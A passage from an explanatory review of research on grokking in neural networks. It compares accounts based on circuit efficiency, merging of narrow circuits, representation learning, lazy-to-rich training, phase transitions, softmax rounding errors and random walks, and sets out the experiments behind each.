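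Nanda suspected that training starts from a rough version of the whole circuit. A head that attends equally to all earlier symbols picks up a little information about the previous one, which makes the second head slightly useful, and each head then strengthens the pressure to improve the other. The circuit would grow gradually, without an intermediate circuit in the sense of a partly general rule. But part of his explanation of grokking is closer to Pope's. He argued that once training loss levels off, the network benefits from memorising more efficiently, and that a natural way to do so is to pick up regularities in the data. He still described the change in the modular addition run as an interpolation between pure memorising and pure generalising.

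### Tests on individual neurons

Pope proposed two ways to check his hypothesis. Both use saliency, a score for how much a neuron contributes to a particular output.

The first test computes each neuron's saliency for every prediction and takes the neuron's median at each epoch. If narrow circuits produce most of the predictions, a typical neuron matters for only a few outputs and its median is low. As broader circuits form, a small group of neurons should come to matter for many outputs, so the right tail of the distribution of medians should lengthen. The second test deletes the k most salient neurons at each epoch and measures the damage to the network's predictions. The damage should increase during training, because individual circuits become responsible for more of those predictions.

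It is unclear whether anyone has run either test as Pope described it, but two studies come close. Merrill et al. saw a small group of neurons take over a network's predictions on sparse parity, which is roughly what the first test should show. Nanda deleted wave components rather than neurons, removing the key frequencies of the final algorithm from the logits of a network learning addition modulo 113. He then measured the loss on the training data, which he called excluded loss. The deletion made almost no difference early on, but from about epoch 1,000 it raised the loss more and more, well before accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

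Both results fit Pope's predictions, but they fit the two-circuit view equally well. If a network shifts its reliance from a lookup table to one general circuit, a few neurons will also come to matter for many outputs, and deleting them will do increasing damage. Distinguishing the views would require running the saliency test in the middle of training. Merging by stages should produce neurons that matter for a moderate share of the outputs, perhaps all those in one region of the table, and this share should grow. Excluded loss could not detect such neurons, because computing it removes only parts of the final algorithm.

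The deletion test could also miss a general circuit. If many neurons vote on the answer, as in the networks of He, Wang and colleagues, deleting a few might have little effect even though the circuit covers the whole task.

Pope also recognised that his tests could show broad circuits replacing narrow ones, but not that coverage was the reason. He thought someone would have to find a set of narrow circuits and a broad circuit that make the same predictions, then check whether the broad one gets stronger or more frequent updates.

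### The learning-rate experiments

Tom Lieberum, who later worked with Nanda on modular addition, was the first reader to try Shah's learning-rate test, in the comments on Pope's post. He raised the learning rate on three tasks, including S5, the composition of permutations of five objects.

| Task | Rate raised once grokking had begun | Rate raised from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 5 and 10 times sped up grokking; 100 times ruined accuracy | Not reported |
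| Modular division | Small increases worked; 5 times destroyed progress; 10 times failed | 5 times worked very well; 10 times failed |
| S5 | No increase worked | Not reported |

Shah at first called the addition runs relatively strong evidence for his view, but they were not good examples of grokking. At the normal learning rate, accuracy on unseen pairs began to climb around step 300, before training accuracy reached 100% at about step 500, so the network had not finished memorising the training pairs when it began to generalise. The S5 run was also unusual because, by Shah's reading, memorising took about 1,500 steps and grokking only about 1,000, although he noted that an earlier starting point would put grokking at 2,500.

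In both of Pope's own runs, with tenfold and fiftyfold increases, training accuracy first collapsed to the level of accuracy on unseen examples. The two then rose together throughout the fiftyfold run, but in the tenfold run training accuracy soon pulled ahead again. Pope concluded that a higher rate makes the network immediately start learning patterns that work on both sets, instead of memorising first. Shah noticed that training accuracy took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover, compared with about 400 to rise the first time.

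This makes even the successful fiftyfold run hard to interpret. Shah had predicted that a network would finish the same transition faster, but this one lost its memorised answers and learned again. He withdrew the prediction. Lieberum suggested the effect might be a property of the task as a whole rather than of the period when grokking begins. The failure isn't evidence for merging, since nobody looked for merged circuits in any of the runs.

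### Confidence and the 2023 scoring

Pope objected to Shah's claim that memorising leaves a network less confident. Shah's reply used a premise that Pope also relied on, that only one training example reinforces each stored answer. Pope concluded from this that a narrow circuit would eventually fade, while Shah concluded that it would never become very strong.

The later evidence mostly favours Shah. Pope was right that memorising is easy to implement, but in the random-label experiments of Varma and colleagues, memorising confidently required larger parameters as the dataset grew. Nanda also saw training loss drop noticeably once a network had switched to the general algorithm, which is expected if the memorising solution had settled at a lower confidence. That lower confidence depends on having enough data and on weight decay, because without weight decay a lookup table could reach any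 confidence by growing its parameters.

When a reader brought up Pope's post in the discussion of the 2023 paper by Varma and colleagues, Shah assessed who had been right in the old debate. He said he had forgotten that the post existed and that the team probably should have cited it. He thought its idea that general circuits get more reinforcement "at least rhymes" with efficiency. He said he had been right that memorising produces less confident answers. He also thought he had been right that no intermediate circuits exist, although the paper implied this less clearly and future evidence could overturn it. He conceded that Pope had been right about smooth growth, since his own guess had involved a random walk.

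The score on confidence seems fair. Shah claimed more about intermediate circuits than the experiments can show, since they would have missed a partly general rule. Pope's point for smooth growth also needs qualifying, because he predicted gradual overall progress made up of separate, fairly quick replacements. The smooth growth of a single general circuit supports his prediction over a random walk, but it isn't evidence for those separate stages.

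Shah also thought that Pope's view would struggle to explain semi-grokking, but he didn't say why. Pope's view practically predicts partial test accuracy, since a network made of circuits that are each right in part of the table should get part of the table right. It is harder for Pope to explain why a network would stop there. If broader circuits always get more reinforcement, merging should continue until one circuit covers everything. Pope could say that merging stalls when the training set is too small to favour the next step, but his post gives no way to calculate that size. The efficiency theory was more specific, because it predicted semi-grokking near the critical dataset size. Shah's objection is therefore fair as a complaint that Pope's view is vague, but semi-grokking does not refute that view.

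### A model with three kinds of pattern

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) proposed another account, with more than two kinds of mechanism but no merging. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, they compared grokking with double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again. They argued that both occur when a network learns patterns that generalise badly before it learns patterns that generalise well but take longer to learn.

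Their model treats a network as a set of n patterns. The probability that pattern i gets a training example right at time t is

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i(t − b_i)))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises at speed α_i, is halfway up at time b_i and levels off at γ_i. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does, so training accuracy is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − p_i). Each pattern also has a score g_i, from 0 to 1, for how well it generalises. If several patterns get a training example right, the model averages their scores to calculate test accuracy.

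Suppose a memorising pattern with g = 0 and a general pattern with g = 1 both get every training example right. Their average g is 0.5, so test accuracy would never pass 50%. Davies and colleagues therefore let one pattern be "preferred", which means that its score alone counts wherever it works. With the general pattern preferred, test accuracy reaches 100%. The preference plays the same role as efficiency in the theory of Varma and colleagues, who call the work of Davies and colleagues the most closely related to their own. However, the model includes no mechanism that produces the preference.

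Davies and colleagues used three patterns: a quick heuristic that generalises well, a slightly slower one that overfits, and a slow one that generalises well and is eventually favoured by training. By changing only the ceilings γ of the heuristic and the slow pattern, they could turn a grokking curve into a double-descent curve.

They also found a heuristic of this kind in a real grokking run. A network trained on modular division learns early that 0 divided by anything is 0. This rule is partly general because it works on unseen problems, but only those with a dividend of 0. It covers 96 of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97, about 1%, and produces a small early rise in test accuracy. The network then memorises, and its accuracy on the other unseen problems falls below chance. Davies and colleagues think this is because the training answers are misleading. For a fixed divisor, every answer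 occurs exactly once, so an answer that appears with that divisor in the training data is wrong for every unseen problem with the same divisor.

The model therefore allows more than two kinds of learned pattern, and its equations set no limit on the number. But the zero rule gives little support to Pope's view, because the network learns the rule before memorising the training set, not between memorising and generalising. Each pattern in the model also follows its own curve, so patterns can overlap or displace one another but never combine.

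### Pope's later view

Pope criticised this work in 2023. He thought that describing patterns as learned at different speeds restated the observation instead of explaining it. One of the paper's authors replied that the aim was to describe grokking and double descent in the same way. Pope also questioned the main new experiment. Davies and colleagues had trained networks of different sizes on division modulo 97 and found that test performance could lag behind training performance as size increased, just as it does over training time. Pope thought this might only reflect the known tendency of larger networks to learn faster and generalise better. Song and Ye later measured such a tendency on modular division, though they also found that larger networks memorise faster.

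By then Pope believed he had been far too excited about grokking in 2022. He now considered it a side effect of mediocre training setups, in which a network first memorises and weak regularisation slowly corrects the mistake. In his own experiments on modular arithmetic, he removed explicit weight decay, used a low learning rate, put the whole training set in every update and calculated the loss at high precision. The networks did not generalise within 30,000 steps, but they did when he used batches of 50 examples, which add randomness to the updates. A reader objected that a network without regularisation might just need millions of steps, so the experiment shows only that regularisation greatly speeds up generalisation.

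Pope described the findings of Nanda and of Merrill et al. as two solutions competing inside a network. He did not argue for any stages between them, though he did not retract the idea of merging. He was more interested in realistic tasks, where many generalisations are possible and pure memorising is an extreme case. Shah had already accepted in 2022 that most networks probably combine narrow circuits into broader ones, so he and Pope disagreed mainly about whether small arithmetic tasks are an exception.

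## Accounts that do not divide the network into two circuits

Shah and Pope argued about circuits as though researchers could identify them in a network. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues they can, because each circuit is a fixed table with its own weight. The circuits in a trained network are not already separated like this, but two teams have separated memorising neurons from generalising ones, while others have explained grokking without circuits.

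### Can one network hold two circuits?

Daniel Filan, interviewing Vikrant Varma in 2024, said he found it hard to picture the two circuits in a real network. If they are two separate sets of connections, the memorising circuit must take up a large part of the network, and signals from each would interfere with the other. If they are two complete settings of the parameters, and training moves from one to the other, a network halfway between them would not produce a blend of the two outputs, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. For example, if the output is the product of two parameters, the settings (4, 1) and (1, 4) both give 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25.

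Varma replied that the circuits are independent only in the theory, where each has its own parameter norm and they interact only by adding their logits. He called this "completely unrealistic" but said it still made good predictions. In real networks, he said, the two circuits share parameters. Much of a network's parameter norm is in the same weights after it memorises as after it generalises, far more than would be expected by chance. He thought this was probably because some weights randomly start out large and both circuits learn to use them.

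Varma also doubted that training only scales a fixed circuit up or down, because copying a circuit can increase the norm less than scaling it. In the simulation's terms, a second copy doubles both the output and the squared norm. Scaling up one circuit to get the same output multiplies the squared norm by 2^(2/κ), which is about 3.2 at κ = 1.2. Copying therefore adds less norm whenever κ is below 2 and the network has room. He imagined several memorising circuits and several generalising ones, with the circuits in each family competing and one memorising circuit gradually turning into another.

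Filan's objection barely weakens the ungrokking result, which depends on how much parameter norm each solution needs, not on where the solution is in the network. But Varma's reply makes it harder to rule out intermediate circuits. If circuits share weights and keep changing form, one of them could pass through forms that are correct on some unseen pairs, which a model made of two fixed tables cannot represent.

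### Separating the neurons

Merrill et al. found a much cleaner separation on sparse parity. Each network had 1,000 hidden neurons and trained on 1,000 strings of forty digits, each +1 or −1. The label was the product of the digits in three fixed positions. To find the neurons that mattered, the team deleted those with the smallest incoming weights as long as the predictions stayed the same. At the end of training, this left 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in five runs.

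These few neurons began growing rapidly only shortly before the transition. Until then, their average norm was about the same as the other neurons'.

A network with eight neurons can use one to detect each combination of the three digits, and Merrill et al. also constructed a version with six. They speculate that the trained networks use something like these designs. If so, a single detector from the eight-neuron version would give the right answer on an eighth of all strings, seen or unseen, so it would be both a component and a partly general rule. A network with one such detector that guessed the rest would score about 56%. But accuracy on unseen strings jumped from chance to perfect, so the detectors probably became effective at nearly the same time.

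The split into exactly two subnetworks comes partly from the method. The team picked out the neurons that survived and grouped all the others together, so any temporary third group would have been counted in the losing subnetwork. They cautioned that the early network was "not exactly memorizing". In transformers that learned modular division, accuracy on unseen problems stayed near zero before grokking. In transformers that learned addition, accuracy on unseen problems before grokking matched the share of problems that a network could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer.

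In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. The random answers follow no rule, so the network could fit them only by memorising them. Without any explicit regularisation, it memorised them and still got nearly all of the unseen pairs right.

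To tell the neurons apart, the team measured how wave-like their weights were. They broke each neuron's weights into waves and calculated

Σ|u_k|⁴ / (Σ|u_k|²)²

where u_k is the strength of wave k. The value is high if a few waves dominate and falls to 1/97 if all waves are equally strong. The neurons fell into two groups, one high and one low. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons from the low end, accuracy on the random answers fell while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. When they deleted from the high end, accuracy on unseen pairs fell and the network kept its random answers.

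Different kinds of regularisation shifted the balance in different ways. With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons became wave-like. The network first reached high accuracy on both sets, then abruptly dropped to about 65% on the training data because it gave the true answers where its training labels were wrong. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the general solution, which survives the loss of a few neurons because several can carry the same wave. Varma suggested in his interview that robustness to dropout might be another form of efficiency, which fits this result. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output.

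These results show that one network can keep a lookup table and a general rule in largely separate neurons. They are weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, where the rule fits every training pair and a table has no lasting use. The low group is also a catch-all for neurons that aren't wave-like. The deletions show that the group was not necessary for unseen pairs once training had finished, but a partly general rule could have existed earlier and disappeared. The separation is compatible with Varma's claim about shared weights. Doshi and colleagues describe weight decay as converting memorising neurons into generalising ones, so the same weights could serve one solution early and the other later.

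### Learning a representation

An older explanation is that the change happens in how the network represents numbers. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy model whose task is to add two numbers from 0 to 9, without wrapping round. Each number has a trainable vector, called its embedding. The model adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that predicts the answer.

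Suppose the model has trained on 6 + 8. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. When the embeddings of all the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, every possible parallelogram exists and the model can add any pair. Liu and colleagues scored a representation by the share of possible parallelograms it contains. They also predicted each model's accuracy by counting the pairs that were in the training set or linked to a training pair by a parallelogram. The predictions closely matched the real accuracy.

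This explanation allows many intermediate states. In an example with the numbers 0 to 5, training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 forces one parallelogram, and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 forces another. Together these imply a third, which links 0 + 5 to 2 + 3. A model that has also trained on 0 + 5 then gets 2 + 3 right, although it can't yet add every pair. Fixing the whole line takes 8 of the 21 possible sums. In a smaller case with four numbers, the training data were enough for the full line, but trained models ended up with every possible arrangement, including partly ordered ones.

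A partly ordered representation with a working decoder is an intermediate circuit in the first sense, a partly general rule. The results of Liu and colleagues on this toy task therefore contradict the claim that nothing lies between memorising and generalising. However, Liu and colleagues built the addition of embeddings into the model, and they found the close match between predicted and real accuracy using one-dimensional embeddings. They warn that their score is too strict in higher dimensions, where a decoder could use one well-ordered dimension and ignore the rest. When they trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, they saw no structure in its embeddings early on, and a circle by the time it generalised perfectly. There may have been no partial order to find, or the two-dimensional projection may have missed it.

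In this account, the delay occurs because the decoder learns to memorise faster than the embeddings become ordered. Liu and colleagues could shorten or remove the delay by slowing or constraining the decoder. They also found that some of the final embeddings' structure existed before training, and linked this to the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) continues this work by separating the representation from its readout in both grokking and double descent.

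### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from the size of the changes that training makes. A network's features are the quantities it computes internally from its input. In lazy training, the parameters move so little that the features stay roughly as the random starting values made them. The network then behaves like a linear model:

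f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the initial parameters and w the current ones. Such a model can fit its training data, but it generalises badly if its random features don't suit the task. In rich training, the features themselves change. On this account, a network groks when it first fits the data lazily and learns useful features only later.

The delay occurs when three conditions hold. The initial features must suit the task poorly, the network must start out lazy, and the training set must be large enough for generalisation but small enough for a gap to open between training and test loss. In the main toy problem, the network learns a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. For 100 inputs, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples, and Kumar and colleagues expected grokking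 at training-set sizes between them.

They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, a tiny change in the parameters is enough to fit the data, so the features barely move. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalisation, and lowering α shortened the delay until it vanished. Adjusting α had the same effect in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, in image recognition, and in a network trained to imitate another network.

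Kumar and colleagues also offer a direct counterexample to explanations based on weight decay. They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked while its parameter norm rose, so grokking does not require a falling norm. The result is weaker evidence against the efficiency theory, because Varma and colleagues had already allowed for another pressure that favours general circuits. The network also minimised squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, while the efficiency argument concerns cross-entropy loss, where larger logits always lower the loss once the network's answers are correct.

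In other respects the two explanations are compatible. Shah speculated that large starting parameters cause grokking by slowing the general circuit, but he did not know why they would slow it. Kumar and colleagues offer a possible reason, which is that large starting parameters make a network lazy. They also suggest that weight decay may help by pushing a network out of lazy training.

In this account, the lazy solution takes the place of the memorising circuit. It is the best fit that the initial features allow, not a lookup table, and its accuracy on unseen examples depends on how well those features happen to suit the task. In the quadratic problem, the test error then falls as the features turn gradually towards the right direction, so the network passes through a continuous range of partly suitable features. That is natural when the answer is a quantity that can be nearly right. For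 modular addition, where an answer is either right or wrong, the experiments with α don't show what the transformer computed on the way to generalising.

Later papers have mostly refined the account of timing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses two phases, a fast approach to the lazy solution and a slow drift towards the rich one. Weight decay triggers or speeds up the second phase. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a badly initialised case of lazy training. It recommends lowering the ratio of the network's initial weights to its target, for example by scaling up the target or scaling down the initial parameters, so that the network learns features from the start. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that parameter norm correlates with grokking but that the causal relationship remains unclear. The subtitle of *A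 Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) proposes one connection, that weight decay induces feature learning.

None of this requires the network to contain two circuits. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) goes further and argues that no theory available at the time could explain grokking in a Gaussian process, a statistical method that has no neurons.

### A phase transition with a mixed phase

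*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) takes its intermediate state from physics. When pressure turns water vapour into liquid, droplets form, the pressure drops, and the droplets coexist with the remaining vapour until further compression turns the rest to liquid.

In their theory, neurons take the place of the vapour. Each neuron's overlap with the target function measures how closely its weights match a useful feature. With little data, every overlap fluctuates around zero. With more data, a second stable value appears, and some neurons move to it while the others stay near zero. The neurons that have moved reduce the network's errors, which weakens the pressure on the rest to move, so a mixture can persist. With still more data, all the neurons move.

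In the team's first example, a network learns a cubic function, and the new stable values appear at an overlap of roughly 1 or −1, far from zero. An individual neuron is therefore in one state or the other, even though the network as a whole can be anywhere in between. The theory also covers modular addition.

This resembles the two-circuit view at the level of single neurons, except that the neurons that haven't moved are unrelated to the target and aren't memorising anything in particular. A half-converted network also doesn't have to follow a partly general rule, because the converted neurons may all strengthen the same general solution. The mixed phase looks more like a general circuit at partial strength than like one of Pope's stages in the dispute with Shah.

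The theory has two limits as an explanation of grokking. First, it describes networks that have finished training. The transition occurs as the amount of data, the noise or the number of neurons changes, so applying the theory to changes during training requires an extra assumption. Second, the main calculation replaces the training set with an average over all possible data. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance, though they report that the same changes in the neurons occur with finite datasets, where the gap exists.

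Researchers also disagree about what kind of transition grokking is. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists arguments for a first-order transition, for critical behaviour, and for something closer to the slow settling of glass, but notes that delay and sudden reorganisation don't by themselves establish any of these. It proposes repeating the measurement at several system sizes to check first whether the change is only a smooth crossover and then, separately, which order of transition it is. In physics, a true transition sharpens as the system grows, whereas a smooth crossover need not.

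### Rounding errors in the softmax

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks without regularisation often fail to grok because of rounding errors in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. A network that has memorised its training set keeps lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, until the exponential for the correct answer is so large that the others are lost to rounding. With 113 possible answers and standard 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by a little over 21. The correct answer's probability then rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0, so learning stalls before the network generalises.

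Weight decay prevents this by keeping the logits small. Prieto and colleagues also got networks to grok without it by replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. When they removed the part of each update that only rescales the parameters, the networks generalised with little delay. The rounding problem explains why some networks never grok and part of why others take so long. It has no bearing on whether an intermediate circuit exists, because it would arise whatever the network went on to learn. But it helps to fill the largest gap in the efficiency theory, since weight decay may matter partly for a numerical reason unrelated to which circuit is more efficient.

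### Which accounts predict ungrokking?

Shah and Varma answer the rival explanations by pointing to ungrokking and semi-grokking. Shah argued that if grokking comes from slow representation learning, there is no reason to expect a grokked network to ungrok. He thought that explanations based on spikes in the loss made no prediction about either effect. He thought the same of explanations based on the scale of the initial parameters, unless scale is the only thing that matters, in which case semi-grokking should not occur.

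The objection is strong against the theory as Liu and colleagues wrote it. Embeddings on a line satisfy every relation that the full table implies, so they also satisfy whatever relations a smaller training set implies, and nothing in the theory would move them off the line. Varma made the same point more mildly to Filan, saying that a representation theory would need a change in efficiency as an extra factor. The two ideas could therefore be combined, with slow representation learning causing the delay and efficiency determining where training ends up.

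An account's failure to explain ungrokking is a weaker objection to it. Shah himself defended partial hypotheses, which make predictions about some questions and not others. The lazy-to-rich account of Kumar and colleagues does not obviously explain why a network would abandon good features when its dataset shrinks, but it is mainly about why the network learns them late. The softmax account similarly covers only why learning stalls.

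Rubin and colleagues' theory appeared after Shah's reply, and it may do better. In this theory, the final state depends on the amount of data, so a network that keeps training on much less data should eventually return to the earlier phase, which would look like ungrokking. First-order transitions also often show hysteresis, in which a system stays in its old state for a while after conditions begin to favour the new one. This could explain why ungrokking networks in Varma and colleagues' experiments kept a test accuracy that networks trained from scratch needed more data to reach. However, the match is only qualitative, and a network that had not finished training could produce the same pattern.

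## Whether the general solution is found by chance or grows steadily

Shah guessed in 2021 that training moves a network mostly at random until it hits the general function, but he did not explain what would keep the network moving once it had memorised its training data. Millidge proposed an explanation in *Grokking Grokking* (2022), but later experiments are strong evidence against it, at least for networks trained with weight decay. They provide much less evidence about whether anything lies between memorising and generalising.

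### A random walk among perfect solutions

Millidge considers all the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly. A network with too few parameters has none. One with just enough has a single perfect setting, which often generalises badly. With more parameters, the perfect settings form disconnected regions. Training reaches a nearby region and stays there, so the network never groks. With still more parameters, the regions merge into one connected surface.

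Training reaches this surface at a more or less random point, and most points on it overfit. The gradient over the whole training set is zero there, so only noise can move the parameters. This noise arises because stochastic gradient descent calculates each update from a small random batch of examples. The parameters drift across the surface in a random walk until, perhaps much later, they enter a region that generalises.

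On this account, weight decay speeds up grokking by narrowing the search. If general solutions have small parameters, pulling the parameters towards zero keeps the random walk in the part of the surface where those solutions lie. Millidge described this as speculative intuition. He also suggested that, because a random walk explores slowly, sampling methods that explore faster should shorten the delay before generalisation.

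A random walk should leave the general region as easily as it enters, yet Varma and colleagues never saw a grokked network stop generalising while its dataset stayed the same. In a follow-up, *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), Millidge offered two reasons why the walk might stay. One is that noise keeps pushing the parameters off the surface and the next update brings them back. Where the loss rises steeply around the surface, they land further from where they started, so they tend to drift out of steep regions and into flat ones, which he expects to generalise better. The other is that flat regions have far more volume, so even an unbiased walk would spend most of its time in them.

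A drift towards flatter regions has a direction, so a network could make measurable progress along the way. The volume argument leaves the search to chance. In its strongest form, the chance account makes three predictions:

1. The network shows no internal sign of the general solution until it is close to finding it.
2. Waiting times vary widely, even between runs that start from the same parameters.
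3. The wait depends on noise, and without noise the network does not grok.

### Sparse parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on sparse parity, where blind search seems especially plausible. As in the experiments of Merrill et al., the label is the product of k particular entries in a string of n. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions. A guess that gets two of the three right predicts the label no better than chance, so a close guess can't be recognised by its accuracy.

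In Barak and colleagues' main experiments, every update used new examples, so the networks had nothing to memorise. These runs show a long plateau followed by sudden success, but not grokking. When they trained networks on small fixed datasets with weight decay, they reliably saw grokking.

Several results conflict with blind search. The time needed to search through parameter settings should grow exponentially with n, but on small problems the number of steps the networks needed grew only roughly as a power of n. That alone doesn't exclude a search through sets of positions, which would scale in a similar way. The timing of individual runs is more informative. If every step had the same chance of success, about 67,000 runs in a million would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues did a million runs, and none succeeded near the start.

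This result is stronger evidence against repeated independent guesses than against a random walk, because a random walk also takes time to cover the distance. A better test of the random walk is to train several times from the same initial parameters and change only the random batches. In such runs the loss curves looked much alike, while changing the initial parameters changed the timing considerably. If training found the general solution through random noise, changing the batches should have led to very different waiting times.

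In another test, of network width, the waiting time levelled off in wide networks. Under random search, it should keep falling as width increases, because a wider network would be like several searches running in parallel.

Barak and colleagues explain this by showing that the gradient can contain information about the answer from the start. In a case they could analyse exactly, the average gradient on the weights of the relevant entries differs detectably from the gradient on the others while the network's predictions are still at chance. Training can therefore keep strengthening the right weights long before accuracy improves. The team measured the furthest any weight had moved from its initial value. This distance grew gradually during the plateau and distinguished networks learning the parity from networks trained on noise.

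### Why steady growth can look sudden

A long plateau followed by a sudden improvement does not require any randomness. Suppose a model's output is the product of two parameters, x and y, and training minimises the squared error between xy and a target of 1. The gradient on x is proportional to y, and the gradient on y is proportional to x. While both are small, neither gives the other much reason to grow. If they start out equal, their product u = xy follows

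du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

This gives an S-shaped curve. If u starts at 0.001, it takes about 2.4 units of time to reach 0.1, and the loss falls by only a fifth. In the next 2.2 units, u rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and nearly all the remaining loss disappears. Neural networks contain many products of this kind, because a signal passes through the weights of one layer and then those of the next.

The contrast is sharper with more factors. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified parity network that divides the input into k blocks, calculates a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. Only one input in each block matters, and its weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the corresponding weights in the other blocks. The weights on the other inputs do not change.

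For example, take three blocks of 100 inputs, with every weight starting at 1. The relevant weight after time t is 1/(1 − t), so in this idealised model it grows without limit as t approaches 1. The approximate error rates are:

| Time t | Relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |

At t = 0.75 the relevant weight has quadrupled, but the network still appears to have learned almost nothing. Barak and colleagues proved that when k is at least 3, the share of time this network spends above 49% error approaches 100% as the blocks get larger. Their proof assumes training without noise.

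Accuracy can make growth look even more sudden, because it depends only on which logit is largest. This doesn't explain why test loss also stays high for so long. Test loss depends on the size of the logits, so if nothing else changed, it should start to fall as soon as the correct answer began to catch up with the wrong one. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, it stayed roughly flat for about 8,000 epochs after memorisation, and explaining that requires looking inside the network.

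### Progress before the jump in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm their network ended up with, so they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, both based on breaking the logits into waves.

Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from the logits except the parts that the final algorithm uses, which are a constant and the 20 wave components that encode the sum of the two angles at each key frequency. If restricted loss falls while ordinary test loss stays high, the general circuit is already producing useful output, but the memorising circuit's output outweighs it.

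Excluded loss does the reverse by removing the five key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training data. A memorising circuit should spread its output over many frequencies, so removing these five should have little effect on it, but the general circuit can't work without them. A rise in excluded loss therefore means that the network is relying more on the general circuit for answers it had memorised.

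| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives both phases, first by favouring the more efficient general circuit and then by removing what is left of the memorising one. This explains why test loss stays flat until cleanup, since the memorising circuit keeps producing wrong answers on unseen pairs until then.

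These results contradict the first prediction of the chance account, because signs of the general solution appear thousands of epochs before the jump. They also contradict the third prediction. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set in every update, which removes the batch noise that is supposed to drive the walk, and all five of their runs still grokked. Pearce and colleagues also used full batches.

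The evidence on waiting times is less direct. All five runs finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times. There was no batch noise, so the differences must come mainly from how each run was set up, such as its initial parameters, rather than from chance during training. That agrees with the parity results. A direct test would train on modular addition several times from the same starting point with different batch noise, as Barak and colleagues did for parity.

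### Where the chance account might still apply

Noise may matter more when there is no weight decay. Pope's networks without weight decay generalised in the time allowed only when he used small batches, which are noisier. This fits Millidge's account, in which only noise can move a network once it fits its data. But Kumar and colleagues saw grokking under plain gradient descent without weight decay, so noise isn't always necessary. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient never quite reaches zero, rounding errors aside, so a network can keep moving without noise.

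Song and Ye's results on network size are also compatible with the general solution being found by chance. Doubling the parameter count roughly halved the time to generalise, much as doubling the number of independent searches would. But a general circuit that grows faster in a larger network could produce the same result, and in the parity experiments extra width eventually stopped helping.

In more recent theory, the network still moves along Millidge's surface of solutions, but a steady force drives it instead of a random walk. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, this slow phase begins after a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The network then moves along the surface in a direction that reduces its parameter norm. Halving the weight decay should therefore roughly double the time before this phase begins. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*,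 similarly argues that after memorisation, gradient descent minimises the parameter norm among zero-loss solutions, and proves this in the limit of infinitesimally small learning rates and weight decay.

In both theories, weight decay alone moves the network. A lower norm only leads to better generalisation if the general solution needs smaller parameters than the memorised one, which Varma and colleagues argued is true for large enough datasets. In one run by Nanda and colleagues without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise and the network did not grok, which supports this picture. The general circuit apparently never formed, rather than forming and staying hidden.

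### Is the last phase only cleanup?

Nanda and colleagues said that the general circuit forms well before grokking, but their measurements show that it continues to improve. Restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, and its curve bends around when grokking begins. If cleanup only removed the memorising circuit, restricted loss should change little.

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this phase in *ExPLAIND*, using a method that splits a network's output into contributions from each parameter, training example and training step. The contributions add up to the output, and a separate term records the influence of weight decay. They applied the method to a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The transformer reached nearly perfect training accuracy at about step 800 and 100% test accuracy at step 1,939.

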